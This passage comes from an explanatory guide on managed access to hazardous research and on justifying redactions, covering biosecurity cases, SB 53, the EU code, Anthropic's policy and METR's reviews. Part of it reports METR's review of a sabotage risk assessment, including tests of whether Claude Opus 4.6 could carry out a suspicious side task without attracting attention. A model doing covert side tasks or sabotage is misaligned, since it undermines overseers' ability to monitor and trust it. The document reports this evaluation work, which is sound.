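Alexanian described the approach as asking what should keep someone out rather than what should let them in. Most people who belong to a recognisable institution and have a reason for wanting the data should get access, and those without an institution can explain why they have none. Giving reasons for a refusal is especially useful because an applicant who learns, for example, that the committee couldn't confirm her employer can send better evidence.

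IBBIS and Microsoft also planned for material to leave the scheme when the risk subsides, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer run the scheme. Microsoft paid for an endowment so that the work doesn't depend on annual grants. The endowment is modelled on one at Stanford University that supports a hundred-year study of AI. Many access schemes lack these arrangements, and withheld files can easily become inaccessible when a laboratory closes or its grant ends.

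The scheme has weaknesses too. Microsoft's public description includes no date for reconsidering the restrictions and no method for deciding that the risk has subsided. IBBIS is also not independent of the study, because Alexanian co-authored it and Microsoft funded the endowment. A scientist who suspects an error in the article therefore has to ask an author's employer for the evidence. The expert committee may prevent any unfairness, but a record of such a scheme should list the committee's members and their ties to the authors.

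Fourteen months after publication, neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have released figures on how many people applied, how many succeeded or how long they waited, so outsiders can't tell whether the scheme has allowed any replications. A low number of approvals could mean that few people applied, that the committee was strict or that the form put people off, so a useful report would also give the number of applications.

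Waiting times for access can depend heavily on staffing. On its *Request for Research Access* form, for scientists who want to use restricted terms or sequences on a platform of biological AI tools, Biohub warns that reviews may take up to 30 days. PhysioNet, a medical data repository, announced in June 2026 that staffing changes were likely to cause significant delays (*Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access*). PhysioNet's main concern is patients' privacy, but a scheme for hazardous models would have the same problem if the person who read the applications left.

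### Bird flu, botulinum and the cost of having no scheme

An earlier dispute over bird-flu research shows the difficulty of withholding details without an access scheme. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish two studies without the details needed to repeat them, but it wanted public health officials and scientists with a good reason to receive the full versions. No system existed for deciding who qualified or for sending them the papers, and nobody could build one quickly.

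In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both studies in full after a delay. The board saw revised manuscripts in March and changed its advice, unanimously for one study and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* published the other in June. The redactions failed partly for practical reasons. A modern panel can avoid these problems if, before voting to withhold anything, it names the organisation that will run an access scheme. If no organisation will run one, the panel's choice is between release, delay and refusal.

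Misunderstandings were also harder to correct while the manuscripts were confidential, because most scientists had to argue about the danger from second-hand descriptions. Early public accounts suggested that one of the viruses was deadlier in the laboratory than the experiments had shown, and the revised manuscript clarified this.

The second dispute began in October 2013, when researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence, mainly because they believed that no existing treatment would work against it. In 2015, a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing treatment did work against it.

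Publishing the sequence might have exposed part of the mistake sooner, because specialists anywhere could have compared the toxin with known ones. Other scientists still had to obtain the material to test the claim about treatment in a laboratory. It would be unfair to blame the whole delay on secrecy, and caution was understandable while the original researchers believed that patients would have no treatment. But outsiders couldn't easily check whether the toxin justified secrecy without the information that was being withheld.

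Machine learning teams can have the same problem. Suppose the hunt team withholds its model because it appears to solve clues unusually well, but some of the test clues were in its training data. If nobody outside the team can examine the model and the data, both the error and the restriction may last for years. The panel should therefore give at least one independent group early access to check the finding that justified the restriction. The record can make that group's report a condition for re-evaluation.

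### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The Microsoft scheme covers the files from one study. Carter and Butchello (2026) proposed general rules in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the non-profit NTI and published in January 2026. They drew on interviews about six existing or planned schemes, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop in September 2025.

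The framework divides tools into four risk levels, according to how much they could help someone misuse biology. A tool may belong in a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across a wide range of organisms. The rules for access also depend on whether users receive the whole model or only send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which leaves the model on the host's computers.

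| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

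For the first check, the host only confirms an email address or telephone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. For users who must also give a reason, the host might hold a video call or inspect an official identity document, and look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. For users who must have a specific project, it would also examine plans and funding documents or speak to a colleague who knows about the work.

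The rules for an API are looser because the host can watch how people use the model. Even a count of requests can reveal unusual behaviour, and the host can refuse a request or close an account. Someone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. For this reason, Carter and Butchello would forbid users to share tools at levels 3 and 4, and suggest asking for a signature instead of a click on "I agree". Neither measure would stop someone determined to break the terms, though a signature might make an honest user read them.

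An API can also widen access, because a small laboratory may lack the computers or expertise to run a model itself. But it gives reviewers less to examine. If the hunt model were available only through a website, a reviewer could send it clues but couldn't check whether this year's answers were in its training data. Carter and Butchello accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for fuller access, so a record should state whether reviewers received the model or only a connection to it.

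According to Carter and Butchello, releasing a model's code and training data but withholding the trained model is sometimes enough to control access, if training requires more computing power than most people can afford. This protection weakens as computing becomes cheaper, so a panel that relies on it should record the estimated training cost and set an early re-evaluation date.

The framework is untested guidance, and Carter and Butchello expect developers to adapt it. They acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment, and their examples of each level may not settle a borderline case. Running an access scheme also costs money. In one of their anonymous case studies, which closely resembles the IBBIS scheme, the costs included staff time for checking each user and legal fees for drafting agreements. A university team with one temporary software engineer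 could probably manage an email check but not a series of interviews.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) put even more weight on checking users, proposing three tiers of checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that filters on a biological model's inputs and outputs are unreliable because nobody can yet predict reliably what an unfamiliar design would do. If they are right, the monitoring that makes API access safer in NTI's framework will be better at catching suspicious patterns of use than individual dangerous designs.

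### Objections to managed access

Gatekeepers may favour applicants from institutions they know. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards established, well-funded organisations and against newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a new institute may be as honest as one at a famous university but have no institutional email address, publications or colleagues whom gatekeepers can telephone. Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested to the National Academies workshop that scientists with fewer resources could help design the rules.

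One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person to assess the evidence because automatic checks are too rigid. A person can accept an unusual explanation, but can also approve someone because of a personal connection. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a different reviewer for appeals would limit favouritism without making the checks rigid again. A scheme with enough applicants could also publish approval rates by region or type of institution. A lower rate for one group would give the committee a reason to review its decisions, though it wouldn't prove bias, since the applications might differ.

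Some legitimate users will not apply. Carter and Butchello heard that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could lead to intimidation or funding cuts, and that a platform run by the US government might deter people in other countries. The gatekeeper should therefore collect only the information it needs, and the record should state who can see the applications and when the gatekeeper deletes them.

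Restrictions can also slow urgent work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, raises this question about the biosecurity data levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed. Their proposed exception for outbreaks helps only if someone can decide within days whether to apply it and scientists already know where the data are. A panel can prepare by naming a person and a deputy who may give access to a withheld item in an emergency.

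Russo's *NRC wants genome data unfettered* reported in 2004 that a US National Research Council committee opposed limits on access to the genomes of microbes, even those that terrorists might use. Its chair, Stanley Falkow, said that the free exchange of information offered much more than any restriction or registration would. AI models that can learn from many genomes at once have since changed the risk, so the committee's conclusion can't settle the matter today. The benefits it described remain, however, and a panel still has to show that a restriction is worth losing them.

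Some developers may cite safety to hide other motives for withholding material. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) wanted funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse for not sharing new methods. David Baker is hard to dismiss as someone who ignores the risks, since The Tech reports that he worked with Horvitz and Wittmann on the original Microsoft test. A panel can respond by offering managed access wherever legitimate users exist. If a company cites only safety but still refuses every qualified applicant, its explanation will be hard to defend.

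Other people may also replicate withheld material and publish it. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two computer science graduates published a model of the same size, trained by a similar method. From then on, OpenAI's restriction protected much less. But replicating the model took work, and the delay had already given researchers six months to study the smaller versions. The possibility of replication is therefore a better argument for a short restriction than for no restriction.

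The record can allow earlier release with a condition such as "or sooner if equivalent code becomes public". The panel then has to check that the public code is equivalent. A cruder copy might solve only 5% of the clues where the original solves 26%, in which case releasing the original would still help cheats. When announcing a match, the panel should also avoid directing people to a copy that few had noticed.

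### An access entry and its yearly figures

In the treasure-hunt example, the panel made the code available to hunt organisers under agreement. The full entry might read:

> The code has been under managed access since 10 March 2026. Any hunt organiser, with or without an institution, may apply to the panel secretary by explaining how they will use the code. The secretary replies within 14 days and gives reasons for a refusal. A panel member who took no part in the decision hears appeals. Users sign an agreement not to pass the code on. The secretary deletes applications after two years. If the panel closes, the town library will run the scheme. The panel will reconsider the restriction on 1 March 2027, or sooner if equivalent code becomes public. By 1 December 2026, there had been nine applications, of which six were approved, two were refused and one was withdrawn. One refused applicant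 appealed and succeeded. The longest wait was 12 days.

The original record contained only the promise of an agreement and a reply within 14 days. An organiser reading this version can also tell whether to apply, what to write and what to do if refused. The figures show that people use the scheme and that an appeal can change the result.

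## Justifying redactions to regulators and outside reviewers

Regulators and outside reviewers need to see the withheld material to judge whether the team had a good reason to withhold it, whereas scientists who apply for managed access want to use it. The public sees only a gap and the team's explanation. Someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions can say whether the explanation is accurate and whether the missing passage would have changed a reader's mind.

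### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a transparency report, which may be part of a system card, by the time they release a new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It may not redact them to avoid embarrassment. It may also remove only as much as necessary, so if one number in a paragraph is a trade secret, the rest of the paragraph should normally stay.

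The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, meaning roughly what kind of information is missing and why. The developer has to do this only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some exception is needed because a full description could itself be an attention hazard, but the developer first decides how much the exception covers. A careful developer would write the full justification, keep it on file and publish a shorter version. An inspector could later compare the two.

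Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't specify when the five years begin, so it is safest to count from the latest published version that contains the redaction. The full text should then still exist if it is needed for an investigation or a lawsuit, but the redaction clause doesn't require the developer to send it to the state.

A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that labeled an alarming test result a "trade secret" to hide it might therefore break two rules, although someone would have to discover this before the rules could be enforced.

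### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know what is in them.

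Developers report accidents to the state separately. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to report it to the office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain description, and states whether internal use of a model was involved.

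California exempts the incident reports, the internal-use reports and employees' reports of concerns from its Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. The exemption gives developers less reason to leave awkward facts out of what they send, but it also prevents the public from checking whether officials read the reports or acted on them.

From 1 January 2027, the office must report yearly to the legislature and the governor, giving anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the law covers few companies, readers might easily match a report of two incidents in a year with news stories, so the office may make the report very general.

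### Why most academic research falls outside the law

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few if any universities could pay for that much computing. Later fine-tuning counts towards a model's total, but whether someone is a frontier developer depends on the computing they themselves have used or intend to use. A laboratory that downloads a very large model and trains it a little further therefore doesn't appear to become a frontier developer.

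The model must also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised model of proteins or software flaws would probably not qualify, however much computing it took. The stricter duties, including the framework and the quarterly summaries, apply only to developers that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

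The threshold for harm is also high. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of a few listed routes such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Most hazardous research projects concern smaller harms or use smaller models.

These definitions may change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update them. A team that relies on falling outside the law's scope should record when it checked the definitions. It can also follow the redaction clause voluntarily, since describing each redaction and keeping the full version for five years takes a small team very little work.

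### How New York and the European Union differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amendments brought the Act, including its approach to redactions, close to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

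The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have gone further by letting the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Summaries written in 2025 may describe that version, so writers citing the Act should check the amended text.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers who sign give the AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model. They can redact the model report only where national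 security law requires it.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator sees | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours; a new office assesses large developers | Full framework and model reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions described | Broadly similar documents | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
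| What developers may remove | Trade secrets and matter affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties | Largely the same | From public summaries: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

In California, the public can see that a passage is missing and object to the reason, but the officials who hear the objection may not have the passage either. In the EU, the AI Office can read the passage, but the public may not know it exists because a summary doesn't mark what it leaves out. A developer subject to both sets of rules could help its readers by stating in the Californian document that the AI Office holds the full version.

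### Anthropic's rules for its own reports

Some developers publish more than the law requires and set their own rules for what to remove. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting a report, but allows for others. Intellectual property includes "confidential business information", which is broader than the trade secrets category in California's SB 53. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. The company handles its SB 53 duties in separate documents. The law's redaction clause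 covers only what a developer publishes to comply with the law, so it may not apply to these voluntary reports.

At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and other staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted one. Until July, all of them were supposed to receive the full text. Version 3.4 therefore reduced the number of insiders who could spot a dubious redaction, while adding a duty to tell the public about each redaction.

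External review is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees who help oversee the company) can decide that a report is significantly redacted. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review when the conditions aren't met. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

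When a full review does take place, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions needed for legal reasons. The trust approves the choice of reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer then publishes answers to four questions about the redactions:

- What is their general nature and scope?
- Does the reviewer agree with the stated reasons?
- Do they strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency?
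- Do any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The last of these, materiality, is probably the most useful to an outsider, because a justified redaction can still conceal the fact that the dispute depends on.

The first condition for compulsory review became harder to apply in November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Expected progress can meet the threshold, but the review clause depends on whether a particular model has crossed it. If Anthropic's next Risk Report covers only models the company places below the threshold,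 the policy might not require a review even after the announcement. The company could settle the question by stating in the report how it interprets the clause.

### What METR concluded about five missing passages

The independent evaluator METR reviewed two Anthropic reports from February 2026, and their findings are easy to mix up. One covered sabotage, the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The other was the company's wider Risk Report.

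For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic gave METR a version of the report with five passages that were missing from the public version. A footnote marked each redaction in the public version. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety.

METR broadly accepted the labels on Anthropic's five redacted passages. It noted that one of the four labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and it would have relabelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little harm to itself. The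 redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

These criticisms are modest, but no reader of the public version could have made them. The remark that one passage could have been partly released is especially helpful, because it shows METR considered whether each redaction was longer than necessary.

Anthropic saw METR's review before publication and could redact sensitive information. Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR disclosed both powers. It also disclosed that it had reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Anthropic had let METR tell people that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because outsiders could have asked why if the review had never appeared.

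### Evidence that was never in the report

Only information that was included in a document can be redacted from it. Much of what METR learned about Opus 4.6 was never in the sabotage report, so it could not have been redacted. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the company should have published each answer.

METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had affected its view. Its list of criticisms includes some that it had dropped or downgraded after private correspondence, and it labels each of these. For example, it had initially found too little information on whether Opus 4.6's training tasks might reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more about its scan for such tasks, and METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor. METR also reported that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and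 that a basic human check had found no sign that these were worse than the rest.

In another case, private evidence undermined a published result. Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did less well than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws. This is much more useful to readers than "we also considered confidential information", because METR explains how the evidence changed its views.

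The second review shows that a report without redactions can still depend on non-public evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comments, but the section relied substantially on non-public tests, internal monitoring and a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but judged that the report's evidence did not adequately establish this. METR based its own view partly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

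The published text concealed a mistake in the survey. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR learned through correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. The other 15 had put the chance below 50%, after some follow-up conversations. METR rated the miscounted answer a significant issue in its original review and prepared an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

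METR found this error by asking about the evidence behind a sentence that everyone could read, so no rule on redactions would have exposed it. A reviewer of a disclosure record should therefore ask for the deleted passages and also for the notes and raw results behind the main claims.

### When most of the important evidence is missing

By the autumn, METR had much more access to Anthropic, which also had much more information to protect from competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

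METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they hid.

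The amount redacted varied greatly between reviews in the same season. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic made no redactions to their review, although it could have redacted or vetoed any of it. Their review was fairly brief and based solely on the company's internal report. A later assessment went deeper, so it contained more confidential information that had to be protected. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare the openness of two reviews.

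METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a statement that other reviewers could copy. It explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. The statement mentions no veto. The right to disclose is worth negotiating before a review begins, because a reviewer who has already seen the evidence under a confidentiality agreement has little bargaining power.

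### Proving that a withheld document is unchanged

Retention rules and reviews depend on the full document staying the same. A team could quietly rewrite it before an inspector arrives, and the inspector might have nothing to compare it with. A hash commitment makes such a change detectable.

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Suppose the hunt panel had used it for Annex 7QK, the private part of its record:

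1. The panel finishes the annex and generates a long random value.
2. It joins the random value to the annex and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It publishes the hash and the name of the function in the public record, and keeps the annex and the random value private.
4. A year later it gives both to an inspector, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published hash, the annex is unchanged.

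The panel publishes *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), where *H* is the hash function and *r* ‖ *m* is the random value *r* followed by the annex *m*.

The random value prevents guessing. Suppose the panel had hashed only the sentence "The easiest clue is number 57." There are 120 test clues, so a cheat could hash all 120 versions of the sentence and find the match in less than a second. With a secret random value of 128 bits, the cheat would also have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each sentence, which would take about ten trillion years per sentence even at a billion billion attempts a second.

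Long documents also need the protection of a random value if the team has published a redacted version. Someone trying to guess the redacted text already knows everything except the gaps, and if a gap hides only a place name or a score, there may be few possibilities to test. The panel must also keep the random value secret until it reveals the document. Website operators often store a similar value, called a salt, next to each hashed password, but if the team published its random value next to the hash, outsiders could test their guesses again.

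Commitments fail more often for practical reasons than mathematical ones. Opening the annex in a word processor and saving it can change its hash, so the panel should store an exact copy and check that it reproduces the published hash. If the panel loses the random value, nobody can verify the commitment. If the annex has several parts, the panel can publish a separate hash for each, made with its own random value, so that it can later show an inspector one part without revealing the others.

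The hash shows only that the document hasn't changed since March. It doesn't show that the document is true, that the annex is complete, or that the reviewers read it. If the panel had invented the volunteer's test, the hash would still match. The date is only as reliable as the place of publication, so a hash on a website that the team can edit is weak evidence of the date. A dishonest team could also publish hashes of two contradictory documents in different places and later reveal the document that suits it. Depositing a single numbered hash with a journal or public archive would prevent most of this.

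Anthropic used hash commitments for software flaws in April 2026, when it described what its Claude Mythos Preview model could do in computer security. Most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company published hashes of documents about some of them and promised to release the documents after the software's makers had had time to respond. Hash commitments work well here because the secrecy is temporary, and once the documents are released, anyone can check the claims against real software.

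Redacted risk reports could use the same technique, but neither SB 53 nor the Anthropic policy requires it. For example, METR wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report. If each review had included the hash of the version METR read, a later inspector could confirm which text the reviewers had approved.

### Can a safety reason hide something else?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a company can call a passage dangerous when it is merely valuable or embarrassing. The people who make that decision usually have a stake in it. Readers can't check whether the label is accurate, and anyone who complains can be accused of wanting to publish dangerous material.

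Sometimes a redaction has both a genuine safety reason and a genuine commercial one. Anthropic told METR that the redactions in the October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A better way of doing AI research is very valuable to its owner, and if faster progress makes AI more dangerous, it is also hazardous in a competitor's hands. A company could therefore give this explanation whether it cared only about safety or only about its lead.

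A public summary can mislead in subtler ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares accounts of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal but said the gain fell short of a doubling. Its confidential text put the central estimate only slightly under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

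The difference matters because the threshold for automated research concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but left out most of the estimate's uncertainty. US intelligence analysts have to avoid this fault in their public versions. A hash would not have revealed the problem, since nobody altered either document, but a reviewer who had read both could see it at once.

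Outside review is the strongest of these checks, but it depends on the company's cooperation. The company grants access, can remove evidence from the published review and may decide whether to invite the same reviewer again. Anthropic tries to limit reliance on repeat invitations by excluding reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work with companies like itself. Having several clients helps only if they don't all prefer the same kind of reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which at least makes it easier to notice if one company restricts an evaluator more than the others.

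Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors normally compare a claim with an accepted standard, but the science of losing control of AI has few settled methods, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra adds that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Even an evaluator with complete access can be wrong, so companies still need to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible after a good private review.

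Some hazards are real and justify redaction, but a safety label can also hide a commercial motive, so it should be harder to use. For each redaction, a team can record in its private file whether it would publish the passage if no competitor could profit from it, and whether it would publish the passage if nobody could misuse it. If it would withhold the passage even if nobody could misuse it, safety is not the only reason, and the public label should mention the other one. The reviewer can then challenge the answers without disclosing the passage.

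Redactions that hide embarrassing facts need a different test, because a team will seldom record embarrassment as its reason. The reviewer can ask whether the withheld evidence makes the project look safer or more dangerous than the public version does. If a company's redactions always remove bad news, the pattern is suspicious even when each redaction has a plausible explanation.

For the hunt panel's re-evaluation in 2027, an outside reviewer might publish this:

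> I read Annex 7QK on 22 February 2027. It matches the hash published on 10 March 2026. The public record omits the annex's tuning settings, its breakdown by type of clue and the price of the computing. I agree that the first two could help a cheat. The panel had labelled the third omission "safety" and changed the label to "commercial" at my request. The breakdown made me more concerned about the model than the public total did, but I still agree with withholding it. The panel could ask me to remove details from this statement but did not.
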